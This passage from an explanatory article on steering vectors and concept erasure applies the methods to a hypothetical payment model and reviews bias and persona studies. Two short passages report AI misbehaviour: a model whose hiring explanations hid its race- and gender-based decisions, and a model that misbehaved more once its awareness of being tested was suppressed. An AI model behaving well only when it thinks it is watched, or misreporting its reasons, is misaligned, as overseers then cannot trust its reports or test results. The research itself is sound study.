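This multiplies the gap along u by 1 − k. At k = 0.5, the scores of 7 and 2 become 3.5 and 1, and the gap halves. At k = 1, the gap closes. At k = 2, the scores become −7 and −2, so the urgent email scores as calmer than the other. If k = 1 doesn't make the decisions equal, the remaining influence must come from elsewhere, such as other directions, unedited tokens or later blocks. Raising k above 1 might hide that influence by pushing in the opposite direction, but the two effects are unlikely to cancel for every email.

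### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Closing the gap along one vector may leave urgency detectable along another. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method from Belrose and colleagues, prevents this for linear classifiers. They proved that when the groups have exactly the same average hidden state, and only then, no linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer.

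The proof in one direction is short. If urgent and calm emails have the same average hidden state, a linear classifier has the same average output for both groups, because its average output over a group equals its output for the group's average hidden state. For the usual (convex) measures of error, a group's average error is at least as large as the error at that average output, so the classifier can't beat a constant answer.

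Projection removal along the difference of means passes this test on the company's 200 pairs, because it turns both invented averages into (0.8, −0.6, 2). It would fail if it used a linear probe's direction instead. The ridge probe computed earlier from the invented numbers pointed along (1.5, 4, 0), and removing that direction leaves the two averages 1.4 units apart. So if the company edits with a probe's direction, another probe can still detect some urgency.

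LEACE meets the same condition while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [q · (h − m) / (q · v)] v, with q = Σ⁻¹v

Here m is the average of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE moves each hidden state along the difference of means and uses q, the direction of a least-squares probe with no penalty, to set how far. For the four invented prompts, q is (0, 1, 0), so the distance depends only on the middle entry, which separates the groups perfectly. LEACE subtracts half of v from the hidden state of each urgent prompt and adds half of v to that of each calm one. The average squared distance moved is 6.25, compared with 6.61 for the affine edit to the midpoint.

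This precision requires a lot of data. With only four prompts, LEACE would move the new email (4, 2, 1) up to a score of 5.25, because its middle entry of 2 is below the average of 3. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, and the company has only 400 prompts to estimate how those entries vary together. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens for their language models. The affine edit seems the better choice for a small set of pairs.

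A smaller change does help when there is enough data. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every block of several models, fitting the edit for each block after editing the earlier ones. They applied LEACE just after the normalisation step, so the rescaling couldn't make the averages differ again before the block used the hidden states. The table shows the results for the smallest LLaMA model in bits per byte of text, where lower numbers mean better predictions.

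| Condition | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 |
| Removing random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| Spectral attribute removal, an earlier method | 3.24 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 |

Removing the same number of random directions did no harm, so the model seems to depend on parts of speech. But the earlier method, which ignores correlations between entries, made the model worse than a predictor that ignores context. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier method also damages other information, and that relying on it would have exaggerated how much parts of speech matter. The company could similarly overestimate urgency's influence if it attributed every change in approvals after an edit to urgency.

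#### What it leaves open

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after the edit, urgent emails have either 0 or 4 in some entry, and calm ones always have 2. No linear classifier can use this entry, but the feed-forward part of a block could, because it is nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that preventing this in general would also destroy useful information.

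The guarantee also covers only the hidden states that LEACE edits. If the company edits only the last token's hidden state, the next block can recompute urgency from the earlier words. Editing every token with LEACE requires a label for every token, and it isn't clear whether "invoice" in an urgent email should count as urgent. Karvonen and Marks mention this lack of token labels as an obstacle to using such methods in current language models.

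*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that, even for linear classifiers, the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the edit. If the company trains a new probe on its 200 pairs after the edit, the mathematics ensures that the probe will do no better than chance. The company learns nothing from that result, so it has to test on new emails.

He and colleagues also proved a limit that applies when two attributes are correlated. Suppose overdue invoices are more likely both to deserve payment and to sound urgent. Then no edit can hide urgency from linear classifiers both across all emails and within each group (those that deserve payment and those that don't) without also destroying all linear evidence of which emails deserve payment. LEACE hides urgency across all emails, so urgency can remain readable within the groups. He and colleagues tested 85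 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found such remaining information in all four image models they tried. Their version of LEACE makes the averages equal within each group instead.

In an earlier experiment consistent with this result, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. The edit reduced the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the difference rose again to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could detect gender across the whole set. Gender was probably still readable within individual professions. The payment model's later blocks stay fixed, so 0.084 is the closer comparison, but retraining the model after the edit could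 restore some of the attribute's influence.

### Building an edit into the weights

Some of these edits don't need any extra code while the model runs, because the company can make an equivalent change to the weights instead. In a recent example, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without any training. The small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presented the result as a new way of programming neural networks.

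The edit was a form of steering. Barry (2026) explains it step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* The small model repeated the same lines until it ran out of space in 93% of its answers to the mathematics problems. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each made up of a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra then took the difference of means at one layer and scaled it to length 1, as the company did for urgency.

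Astra then changed the output vectors of the neurons in two blocks. In the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … that a feed-forward part adds to the stream, these are the vectors w. Astra replaced each chosen vector w with

w′ = w − k (u · w) u

If every neuron in the block gets this change, the sum becomes

new output = old output − k (old output · u) u

This is projection removal with strength k, applied to what the feed-forward part adds. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, describing the edit as a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the model's current activity. Projection removal, the affine edit and LEACE also fit this description, whereas fixed subtraction always pushes with the same strength.

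Barry lists the accuracy that Astra measured on practice problems as it tried different versions.

| Edit to the two blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All neurons, k = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, k = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, k = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per block, k = 6 | 55% |

At k = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit of looping now subtracts 5. This suits a model that is stuck in loops, but it would be wrong for urgency. If the chosen neurons normally add 5 more units for an urgent email than for a calm one, they would now add 25 fewer, and the model might penalise suppliers for mentioning a deadline, so the company should keep k at 1.

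Astra's choice of neurons also made the edit selective, because it affects only tokens where those neurons are active. Barry later chose the neurons by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, requiring a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. His version changed about 16,000 weights instead of 130,000 and did as well on the mathematics problems (51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test). The company could try something similar with urgent and calm tokens.

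Editing two feed-forward parts does not remove what the token embeddings, the attention parts and the other blocks add along u. To apply projection removal throughout the model, the company would have to remove u from every token embedding and from the output weights of every attention and feed-forward part, which would make the urgency score zero at every block. Adding c times u to each embedding would turn this into an affine edit, because no later block could change the score. Fixed subtraction is simpler, since it only requires adding a constant vector to one part's output.

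This is exact only when all blocks share a single vector, although the best vector usually differs between blocks. It is also inexact in models such as Gemma 2, which normalise each part's output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation multiplies each entry by its own learned number, which can bring back some of the removed direction.

Edited weights run in any software that can run the original model, with no extra computation. But the company can't easily switch the edit off for a single request or adjust its strength, so it makes sense to test the subtraction as a line of code before editing the weights.

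## What subtraction has achieved in tested applications

Hiring is the tested application closest to the payment company's problem. A model reads a document and answers yes or no, and a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name, may change the answer. The most informative study is by Karvonen and Marks, who used the affine edit and measured its effect on interview decisions, the overall interview rate and the model's general knowledge.

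### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks gave the model about 110 real résumés of IT workers, each several times, changing only the name, email address and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They asked the model whether to interview the applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same résumés, such as the Black and White versions, so it reflects how much the changed details influenced the model's answers.

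Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. The reported gaps are averages over the four instructions, so even the results without the edit include the effect of these instructions.

Prompting seemed to be enough in a simple setting, where racial gaps were about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer would include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any model and scenario was 12 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, even after they deleted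 every phrase about diversity from Meta's text.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race and gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing in part her long experience in government IT, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing in part that his experience was in government. The payment company shouldn't rely on a model's explanation to show whether a deadline affected its decision.

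#### The edit and its results

Karvonen and Marks computed the race and gender directions from an existing set of short synthetic scenarios, rather than from résumés. The scenarios involve decisions such as hiring and lending, and the person's race or gender varies. For each block, they computed the difference of means over all tokens, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. While the model processed a résumé, they applied the affine edit to both directions at every token and after every block, using the midpoint between the groups as the reference value.

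Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. It also makes the vector point in a different direction from the difference of means, so a linear probe could probably still detect some information about race or gender after the edit. Hiring decisions can still be equal as long as the model doesn't use that information.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to less than 2.5 points in all cases and less than 1 point in most. It also worked in a scenario with General Motors as the employer and a demand for exceptional candidates. The commercial models' hidden states weren't available, so there is no comparable result for them.

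Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, where race could be inferred only from a college. They added a line about membership of an alumni network, either of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory University. Without the edit, the models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The edit removed most of this preference, although the vectors came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This is the strongest sign that the vector captures something more general than a list of names. They acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige, region and field of study, but argue that an edit aimed at race wouldn't have worked so well if those had been the main cause.

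For an employer, this is a practical advantage over deleting names from résumés, which leaves the college in place. Similarly, the payment company could delete the phrase "within the hour" from an email but would have more trouble deleting a story about a stranded driver.

#### What it cost

Karvonen and Marks measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They also recorded the average interview rate, which an edit could change even if it closes the gap. The interview rates below are from the realistic setting.

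| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was negligible in the first two models but noticeable in Gemma-3 12B. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove, the interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias.

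That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate rose by 13.5 points. If the edit had only raised everyone to the rate of the best-treated group, the average would have risen by about half of the race gap plus half of the gender gap. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, the largest in the study, the rise would have been only about 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more likely to offer anyone an interview. In a payment system, the same side effect would lead the model to approve more requests of every kind, including forged ones, and a test that measured only the gap between urgent and calm emails would miss it.

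#### Why zeroing the direction damaged Gemma-3

In early trials, Karvonen and Marks used projection removal, which severely impaired the Gemma-3 models but not Gemma-2 27B or Mistral Small 24B.

The offset in a projection score can be much larger than the difference between the groups. Suppose the two groups' average scores are 500 and 505. Projection removal subtracts about 500 from every score, which pushes the hidden states far outside their usual range. The affine edit to the midpoint moves each average by only 2.5.

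Large offsets are more likely when hidden-state vectors are very long, and Gemma-3's are exceptionally long. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this may explain the damage, but they didn't test it. Their finding that dividing by the standard deviation reduced the drop in MMLU scores in these models is consistent with this explanation. The payment company can check for a large offset before it edits anything by comparing the two groups' average scores with the distance between those averages.

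### Weaker results in two small models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got a much less encouraging result. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants. Each university applicant had a grade average, a number of activities and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White person. Gemma's admission rate was about 15 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black ones, and LLaMA's hiring rate was more than 25 points higher for Asian applicants than for White ones.

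Their bias score starts from a single profile with four different names. It takes the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, averages this over all profiles and multiplies by 100:

bias score = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's average score for admissions was 13.5, so the name changed the decision for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

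This score can detect an influence that a difference in rates hides. If a Black name helps on ten résumés and hurts on ten others, the interview rates stay equal, although the name changed twenty decisions. So the small gaps that Karvonen and Marks report after their edit don't prove that names had almost stopped mattering. But the bias score can overstate racial bias. Two White names might also get different decisions on a borderline profile, and the score would count such differences between names as racial bias.

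#### Instructions that made the models useless

Nguyen and Tan first tried adding a sentence to the prompt. The table shows the results for admissions, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: acceptance | LLaMA: bias score | LLaMA: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 14.2 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 0.9 | +47 |
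| The same, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 0.05 | +48 |
| No affirmative action | 0 | −55 | 16.5 | +28 |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.5 | −52 | 0 | +48 |

Gemma reached a bias score of 0 by rejecting every applicant, and LLaMA did so by accepting almost all of them. A bias score is therefore of little use without the acceptance rate. Models this small also follow instructions poorly, so the table is weak evidence of how a larger model would respond to a line about ignoring deadlines.

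#### An edit in hundreds of directions

Nguyen and Tan then looked for race in the hidden states. They didn't use a single vector. They trained a subspace, meaning a whole set of directions, with 500 dimensions out of 2,048 in Gemma and 1,000 out of 3,072 in LLaMA. The training method, distributed alignment search, works by swapping:

1. Run the model on applicant A and on applicant B.
2. In A's hidden state, replace the part that lies in the subspace with the same part from B.
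3. Compare the resulting decision with the model's decision on A's qualifications with B's name.
4. Adjust the subspace until the two decisions agree as often as possible.

On test profiles, they agreed 74 to 85% of the time. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's part of the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. This affine edit, made in hundreds of directions at once, cut Gemma's bias score by 37 to 57%, and LLaMA's score in admissions by 32%.

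The subspace from the admissions task also helped with hiring. But changing the wording of the admissions prompt, or stating the applicant's race, could make the edit fail. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA. Nguyen and Tan interpret their results to mean that the models may represent race somewhat differently whenever the task changes a little.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this finding and took their vectors from separate data partly to test it. Their edit transferred much better, for which there are three possible explanations. Their models are roughly four to thirteen times as large and may represent race more generally. They also edited every block, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspace was specific to one block and token. Finally, a 500-dimensional subspace has a lot of freedom to fit the details of one prompt template, while a difference of means over many different scenarios has very little.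 Nobody has run both methods on the same model to separate these explanations. The third seems the most useful for the payment company, because it is a reason to vary the contrast pairs and prefer a simple estimator.

### Gender, race and other social biases in generated text

Cyberey and colleagues derived gender vectors from sentences that ChatGPT wrote with gendered or stereotyped words. They applied projection removal at every input token in a single block, between 19 and 37 depending on the model. Their bias score measures the typical size of the difference between the probabilities of female and male words when the model has to name the gender in a sentence. The score fell in all eight models. The best result was in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 0.65 to 0.02, and the worst was in OLMo-2-7B, from 0.63 to 0.37.

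The test shows that the edit suppresses the model's representation of gender, but not that the model treats men and women more equally. Only half of the sentences had their explicitly gendered words replaced with neutral ones. In the other half, "female" is the correct output for a woman, so a score near zero means that the model no longer identifies gender when the sentence states it.

Two further tests on Qwen-1.8B come closer to that. In the first, the model filled in a missing pronoun in about 1,200 sentences, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. After the edit, neutral pronouns were the most probable, and "he" and "she" were about equally likely. The second test does measure influence. The model had to give the occupation of a named person who works at, for example, a hospital. The test used 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 neutral first names. Before the edit, the jobs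 that differed most between feminine and masculine names were "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare and "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology. The edit greatly reduced most of these differences.

An earlier version of the paper reports that scores on the gender vector still correlated with the model's bias in the pronoun test, at 0.82. But the vector's zero point didn't carry over to the new task, so almost all the scores were positive, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". Editing in proportion to the score therefore corrected the male-biased sentences too little, and making the edit stronger didn't help. Cyberey and colleagues improved the result by first subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences.

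For race, Cyberey and colleagues used pairs of texts in African American and mainstream White American English, including tweets with human translations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B for the writer's most likely race. After the researchers removed the projection, both models gave "Black" and "White" about the same probability. This again shows that the models stopped naming the attribute, but the researchers didn't test whether any decision about the writers changed. Their main results also include no comparison with prompting or test of general ability.

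*Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, compared steering vectors with other methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. The team computed eight vectors for biases such as age, gender and race from part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, and tuned each vector on it. Scores improved by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. The vectors beat prompting in every case and fine-tuning in 12 of 17, and they affected MMLU scores less than any other method did. Because the gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, a study that reports only the benchmark it tuned on may overstate how well its vectors work elsewhere.

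### Optimism about financial news

Language models tend to be too positive when they judge whether news is good or bad for a company. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tried to correct this in Gemma-2-9B. They collected about 2.1 million short Reuters alerts about American companies, published overnight between 2015 and 2024, and had the model classify each as positive or negative for the share price.

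They took their vector from a ready-made sparse autoencoder instead of computing it from contrast pairs. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, each with its own direction in the hidden states. They picked a feature whose public description mentions positive sentiment and appreciation. After block 20, they added or subtracted a fixed multiple of its direction at every token.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifications were useful for trading by simulating a fund that each day buys shares with positive news and bets against those with negative news. They judged the fund by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary.

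| Condition | Alerts classified as positive | Average return after a positive classification | Average return after a negative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest subtraction | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| No steering | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| Strongest addition | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

Subtraction raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. The improvement is small, and the researchers tested the different subtraction strengths on the same alerts they used to report the results. Some optimism also remained, because only 48.7% of the alerts had a positive return.

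Chen and colleagues compared the steered model with the unsteered model and with prompting. Telling the model to be less optimistic made it classify almost nothing as positive (0.2% at most), and the Sharpe ratios at the two extremes of the prompt instructions were 0.28 and 1.67. They did not compare their feature with a vector from contrast pairs, so the payment company can't learn from this study whether a sparse autoencoder is better than a difference of means.

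The results look as if subtraction raised the threshold for a positive classification, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret them. Since the model gives a probability for each answer, they could have raised the threshold directly, without steering, by accepting "positive" only above, say, 60%. This simpler correction might have done just as well.

#### Concept leakage

Chen and colleagues also argue that steering is cleaner than prompting, because an instruction intended to change one concept also changes the model's representation of others. They call this concept leakage, and measured it for risk aversion but not for optimism. They had the model choose between a fund of American shares and government bonds, with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse, and compared the activity of 7,278 features, grouped into 46 economic topics. Activity rose most for risk aversion,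 but it also changed for other topics, by up to about half as much.

They also asked questions for which risk aversion should be irrelevant. One offered a choice between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. The model chose the $7 million project when given a strong enough instruction to be risk-averse, but it chose the $12 million project at every steering strength they tried.

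This second result is more convincing. Steering adds one feature's direction to the hidden states, so an autoencoder that reads them at the same place is almost certain to show little change in other concepts. Those concepts could still change in later blocks. The choice between the projects depends on the whole model, and the steered version did better on that test. A similar check for payments would be easy to build. The model should refuse an invoice with the wrong bank details, however urgent or calm it takes the email to be.

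### Character traits and awareness of being tested

The applications described so far concern attributes of the input, but researchers have also subtracted vectors for the model's own character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) worked mainly on malice ("evil"), sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts in *Persona Vectors*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave small Qwen and Llama models opposite system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation, and took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which builds vectors for the same traits, lists prompts of this kind, including an instruction to give answers "focusing on harming people and causing suffering" and an opposite instruction to give answers that are "ethical, helpful, and focused on human wellbeing".

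The traits can become stronger when a developer trains a model further on flawed data. *Persona Vectors* reports that fixed subtraction while the model writes its answers reduces them again, but that stronger subtraction also lowers general ability, as measured by MMLU. Adding the vector during the further training and leaving it out afterwards gave a better trade-off. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights. The payment company isn't retraining its model, so it would have to accept the loss of general ability from subtracting at run time or keep the subtraction weak.

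Such vectors may be reusable. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), off-the-shelf persona vectors rival vectors made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

Anthropic has also used subtraction to check whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to being tested and repeated some of its safety tests. Misbehaviour became more frequent in some cases, which suggests that awareness of the test had been improving the results.

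Here researchers use subtraction as an experiment and don't intend to deploy the edited model. They subtract the model's recognition that it is being tested to see whether that recognition influences its behavior. This is hard to measure with paired prompts, because a tester can't easily write a test that the model is sure to mistake for real use. But the edit may also make the model misbehave more by damaging it, so the result is informative only if random vectors of the same size have a smaller effect.

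### How the studies compare

| Study | What differed between the inputs | What the researchers measured | Check for harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronouns, or college | Gap in interview rates | MMLU, overall interview rate |
| Nguyen and Tan | Name | Decisions on the same profile | Overall acceptance rate |
| Cyberey and colleagues, main test | Gender or dialect in the text | Gender or race that the model names | None in the main results |
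| Cyberey and colleagues, job titles | Name | Job titles | None in the main results |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing: one version of each alert | Share of positive classifications | Returns; questions with a fixed answer |
| *Persona Vectors* | Nothing: ordinary questions | Average strength of the trait | MMLU |

The two hiring studies and the job-title test measured influence. The work on financial news and character traits measured an average level, which suited its purpose because excessive optimism or sycophancy is a problem of level. The drop from 67.6% to 58.4% is therefore not evidence that subtraction makes a model less easily swayed by the tone of an alert. To test that, Chen and colleagues would have needed two versions of each alert with the same facts, one cheerful and one flat.

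Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence for the payment company because they measured influence on a yes-or-no decision, included prompting in the baseline and tested general knowledge. Their task was easier than the company's in one respect, since an applicant's race should never affect an interview decision and they could aim for a gap of zero. But urgency is sometimes a good reason to pay today, and none of these studies tested an attribute that the model should use in some cases and ignore in others.

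## Whether the vector stands for the attribute it is named after

Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the gaps in interview rates, but this doesn't prove that their vectors represent only race and gender. The person who writes the prompts names the vector. The payment company would call its vector "urgency" even if it also represented something else, and subtracting that vector might still reduce approvals of urgent emails.

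### One name for several attributes

Matched pairs can keep rudeness or message length out of the vector, but they don't help when the attribute combines several different things, as political orientation does. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang et al., AAAI 2026) mentions that France's National Front, popularly described as far right, supports left-leaning economic policies. A vector computed from "left" and "right" statements therefore depends on which issues the statements cover.

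Hu and colleagues replaced the single axis with four.

| Dimension | Left-leaning side | Right-leaning side |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

Hu and colleagues built a dataset of about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and computed vectors for each of four dimensions in eight open models. In Llama3-8B, the correlation between the vectors for a left-leaning position and for authority was 0.85 at block 8 and −0.17 at block 28. They attribute the separation of the two concepts to using four dimensions, but they used the same dimensions at both blocks, so the change only shows that the model separates the concepts as it processes the text.

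Their comparison with a single-axis probe is better evidence. That probe did reasonably well on new statements from their dataset, but its accuracy fell on statements from two political questionnaires, while the probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate. A test on texts similar to the training texts can therefore miss a mixed vector, because the test texts contain the same mixture.

Urgency could also be a bundle of a near deadline, a threatened loss and a pressing tone. Suppose the model represents these three along perpendicular directions and the company's vector points equally along all of them. An email with 3 units of deadline, no threat and a neutral tone has the components (3, 0, 0). Projection removal turns them into (2, −1, −1). Most of the deadline component remains, and the email now looks unusually relaxed in the other two respects. The company could check for this by computing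 a separate vector for each component and taking the dot products of the unit vectors at the block it plans to edit.

The best evidence that a vector can stand for the attribute it is named after comes from *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026). They computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness, from two million stories written by language models. The stories came in pairs that shared a setup, and they covered five languages and ten genres. The researchers then scored 128,000 real chats and 128,000 web texts on every vector and had another model check the highest-scoring texts. In each of three model families, the highest-scoring texts for every vector included at least one that clearly expressed its concept, and for about 99% of the vectors they included at least 16. Adding the vectors also moved the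 models' answers towards the named concepts.

These results make it unlikely that most of the vectors represent quirks of the synthetic stories. But the checking model received up to 128 texts for each side of a pair, so many irrelevant texts may have scored just as high on a vector as its 16 good examples. The direction also depends on the chosen opposite, as Scherbakov and colleagues stress, so "urgent rather than leisurely" would be a more accurate name for the company's vector.

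### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector from perfect pairs may not be the only one that has its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't single out one vector. A small edit changes the output scores, which the model converts into probabilities, roughly in proportion to its strength:

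output(h + k v) ≈ output(h) + k J v

J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output score changes with each entry of the hidden state. Now suppose that later blocks ignore some component n, so that J n = 0. Then

J (v + n) = J v + J n = J v

Adding v plus any multiple of n has the same effect as adding v, so infinitely many vectors have this effect.

In the invented example, suppose that later blocks ignore the third entry of the hidden state. Then adding v = (3, 4, 0) or v′ = (3, 4, 20) changes the decisions in exactly the same way, although the two vectors point 76 degrees apart. The company can't tell from the decisions alone which vector the model uses for urgency.

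Scoring and projection removal can still distinguish v from v′. On the unit-length version of v′, the calm prompt of pair A scores 3.2 and the urgent one 2.5, so v′ is unsuitable for scoring. The argument also covers only fixed additions and subtractions. Projection removal along v closes the gap of 5 between the urgent and calm averages, but along v′ it leaves a gap of 4.7, because the size of the subtraction depends mostly on the third entry.

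Every component may affect the output at least slightly. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the hidden state. Because it has far more rows than columns, the output could respond to every direction. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a component that doesn't matter for one email may matter for another. To estimate how many directions have no effect on the output, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts and found that Llama's hidden states varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But the hidden states from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 directions, and later blocks might still respond to a direction along which ordinary prompts hardly vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they didn't verify this step.

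#### The tests with perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness. They steered each model with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, then used classifiers to rate the trait in the outputs for 100 new prompts. They compared the ratings using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual ratings, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

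This is weaker support than it seems. The random vectors had length 1, but the formula for v doesn't scale it to that length. If v had length 5, as in the invented example, adding a random vector would turn it by only 11 degrees, so the outputs would probably not change much.

In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the perpendicular vector to the length of v and measured the output scores directly. Adding it to v shifted the scores by 54 to 105% as much as steering with v alone had, so the perpendicular vector does affect what the later blocks compute.

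Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more than adding a perpendicular vector to v did. But v is about √2 times as far from such a random vector as it is from v plus a perpendicular one. If the model responded equally to all directions, adding the perpendicular vector would change the scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as much as replacing v. The ratios for Qwen are 0.67 to 0.73. The ratios for Llama are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, because v affects Llama's output more than a random vector does, which suggests that v is special.

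The cosine between the difference-of-means vector and a vector from PCA ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two produced similar trait ratings, with d at most 0.25. This is some evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, although the ratings could also be similar because neither vector had much effect.

#### Better evidence, and the reply

Other researchers have found stronger evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all did so. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt and reported that no type was clearly better than the others. According to Nadaf, these vectors pointed in different directions but had comparable effects.

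The reply is that the company can examine the hidden states from its contrast pairs as well as the model's behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) used artificial data in which the true direction of each feature was known. The better the two groups of hidden states separated, the closer the computed vector was to the true direction.

In a real model, however, a vector can separate new examples well and still depend heavily on which examples it was computed from. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from eight stories with a concept and eight with its opposite. These vectors scored a new story with the concept above one with its opposite 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model, but two vectors computed from separate sets of stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and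 0.93, and with 500 it was above 0.99. The company could split its 200 pairs in half, compute a vector from each half and compare the two. A high cosine would rule out noise, but not a flaw that all the pairs share.

Nobody knows the true direction for urgency in a real model, if there is one. *Behavior Is Not Representation* uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. For 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, Shukla broke steering vectors down into these features and checked whether the feature for the right concept was among the top 20. It was at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. This result counts against either the steering vectors or the autoencoder. Scherbakov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders failed to recover a model's true features. An autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct whole hidden states, so it may handle the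 difference between two of them badly.

Having many equivalent vectors is harmless if the payment company only wants equal decisions, but it matters if the company tells an auditor that it has found the one place where the model represents urgency.

### When length changes the meaning

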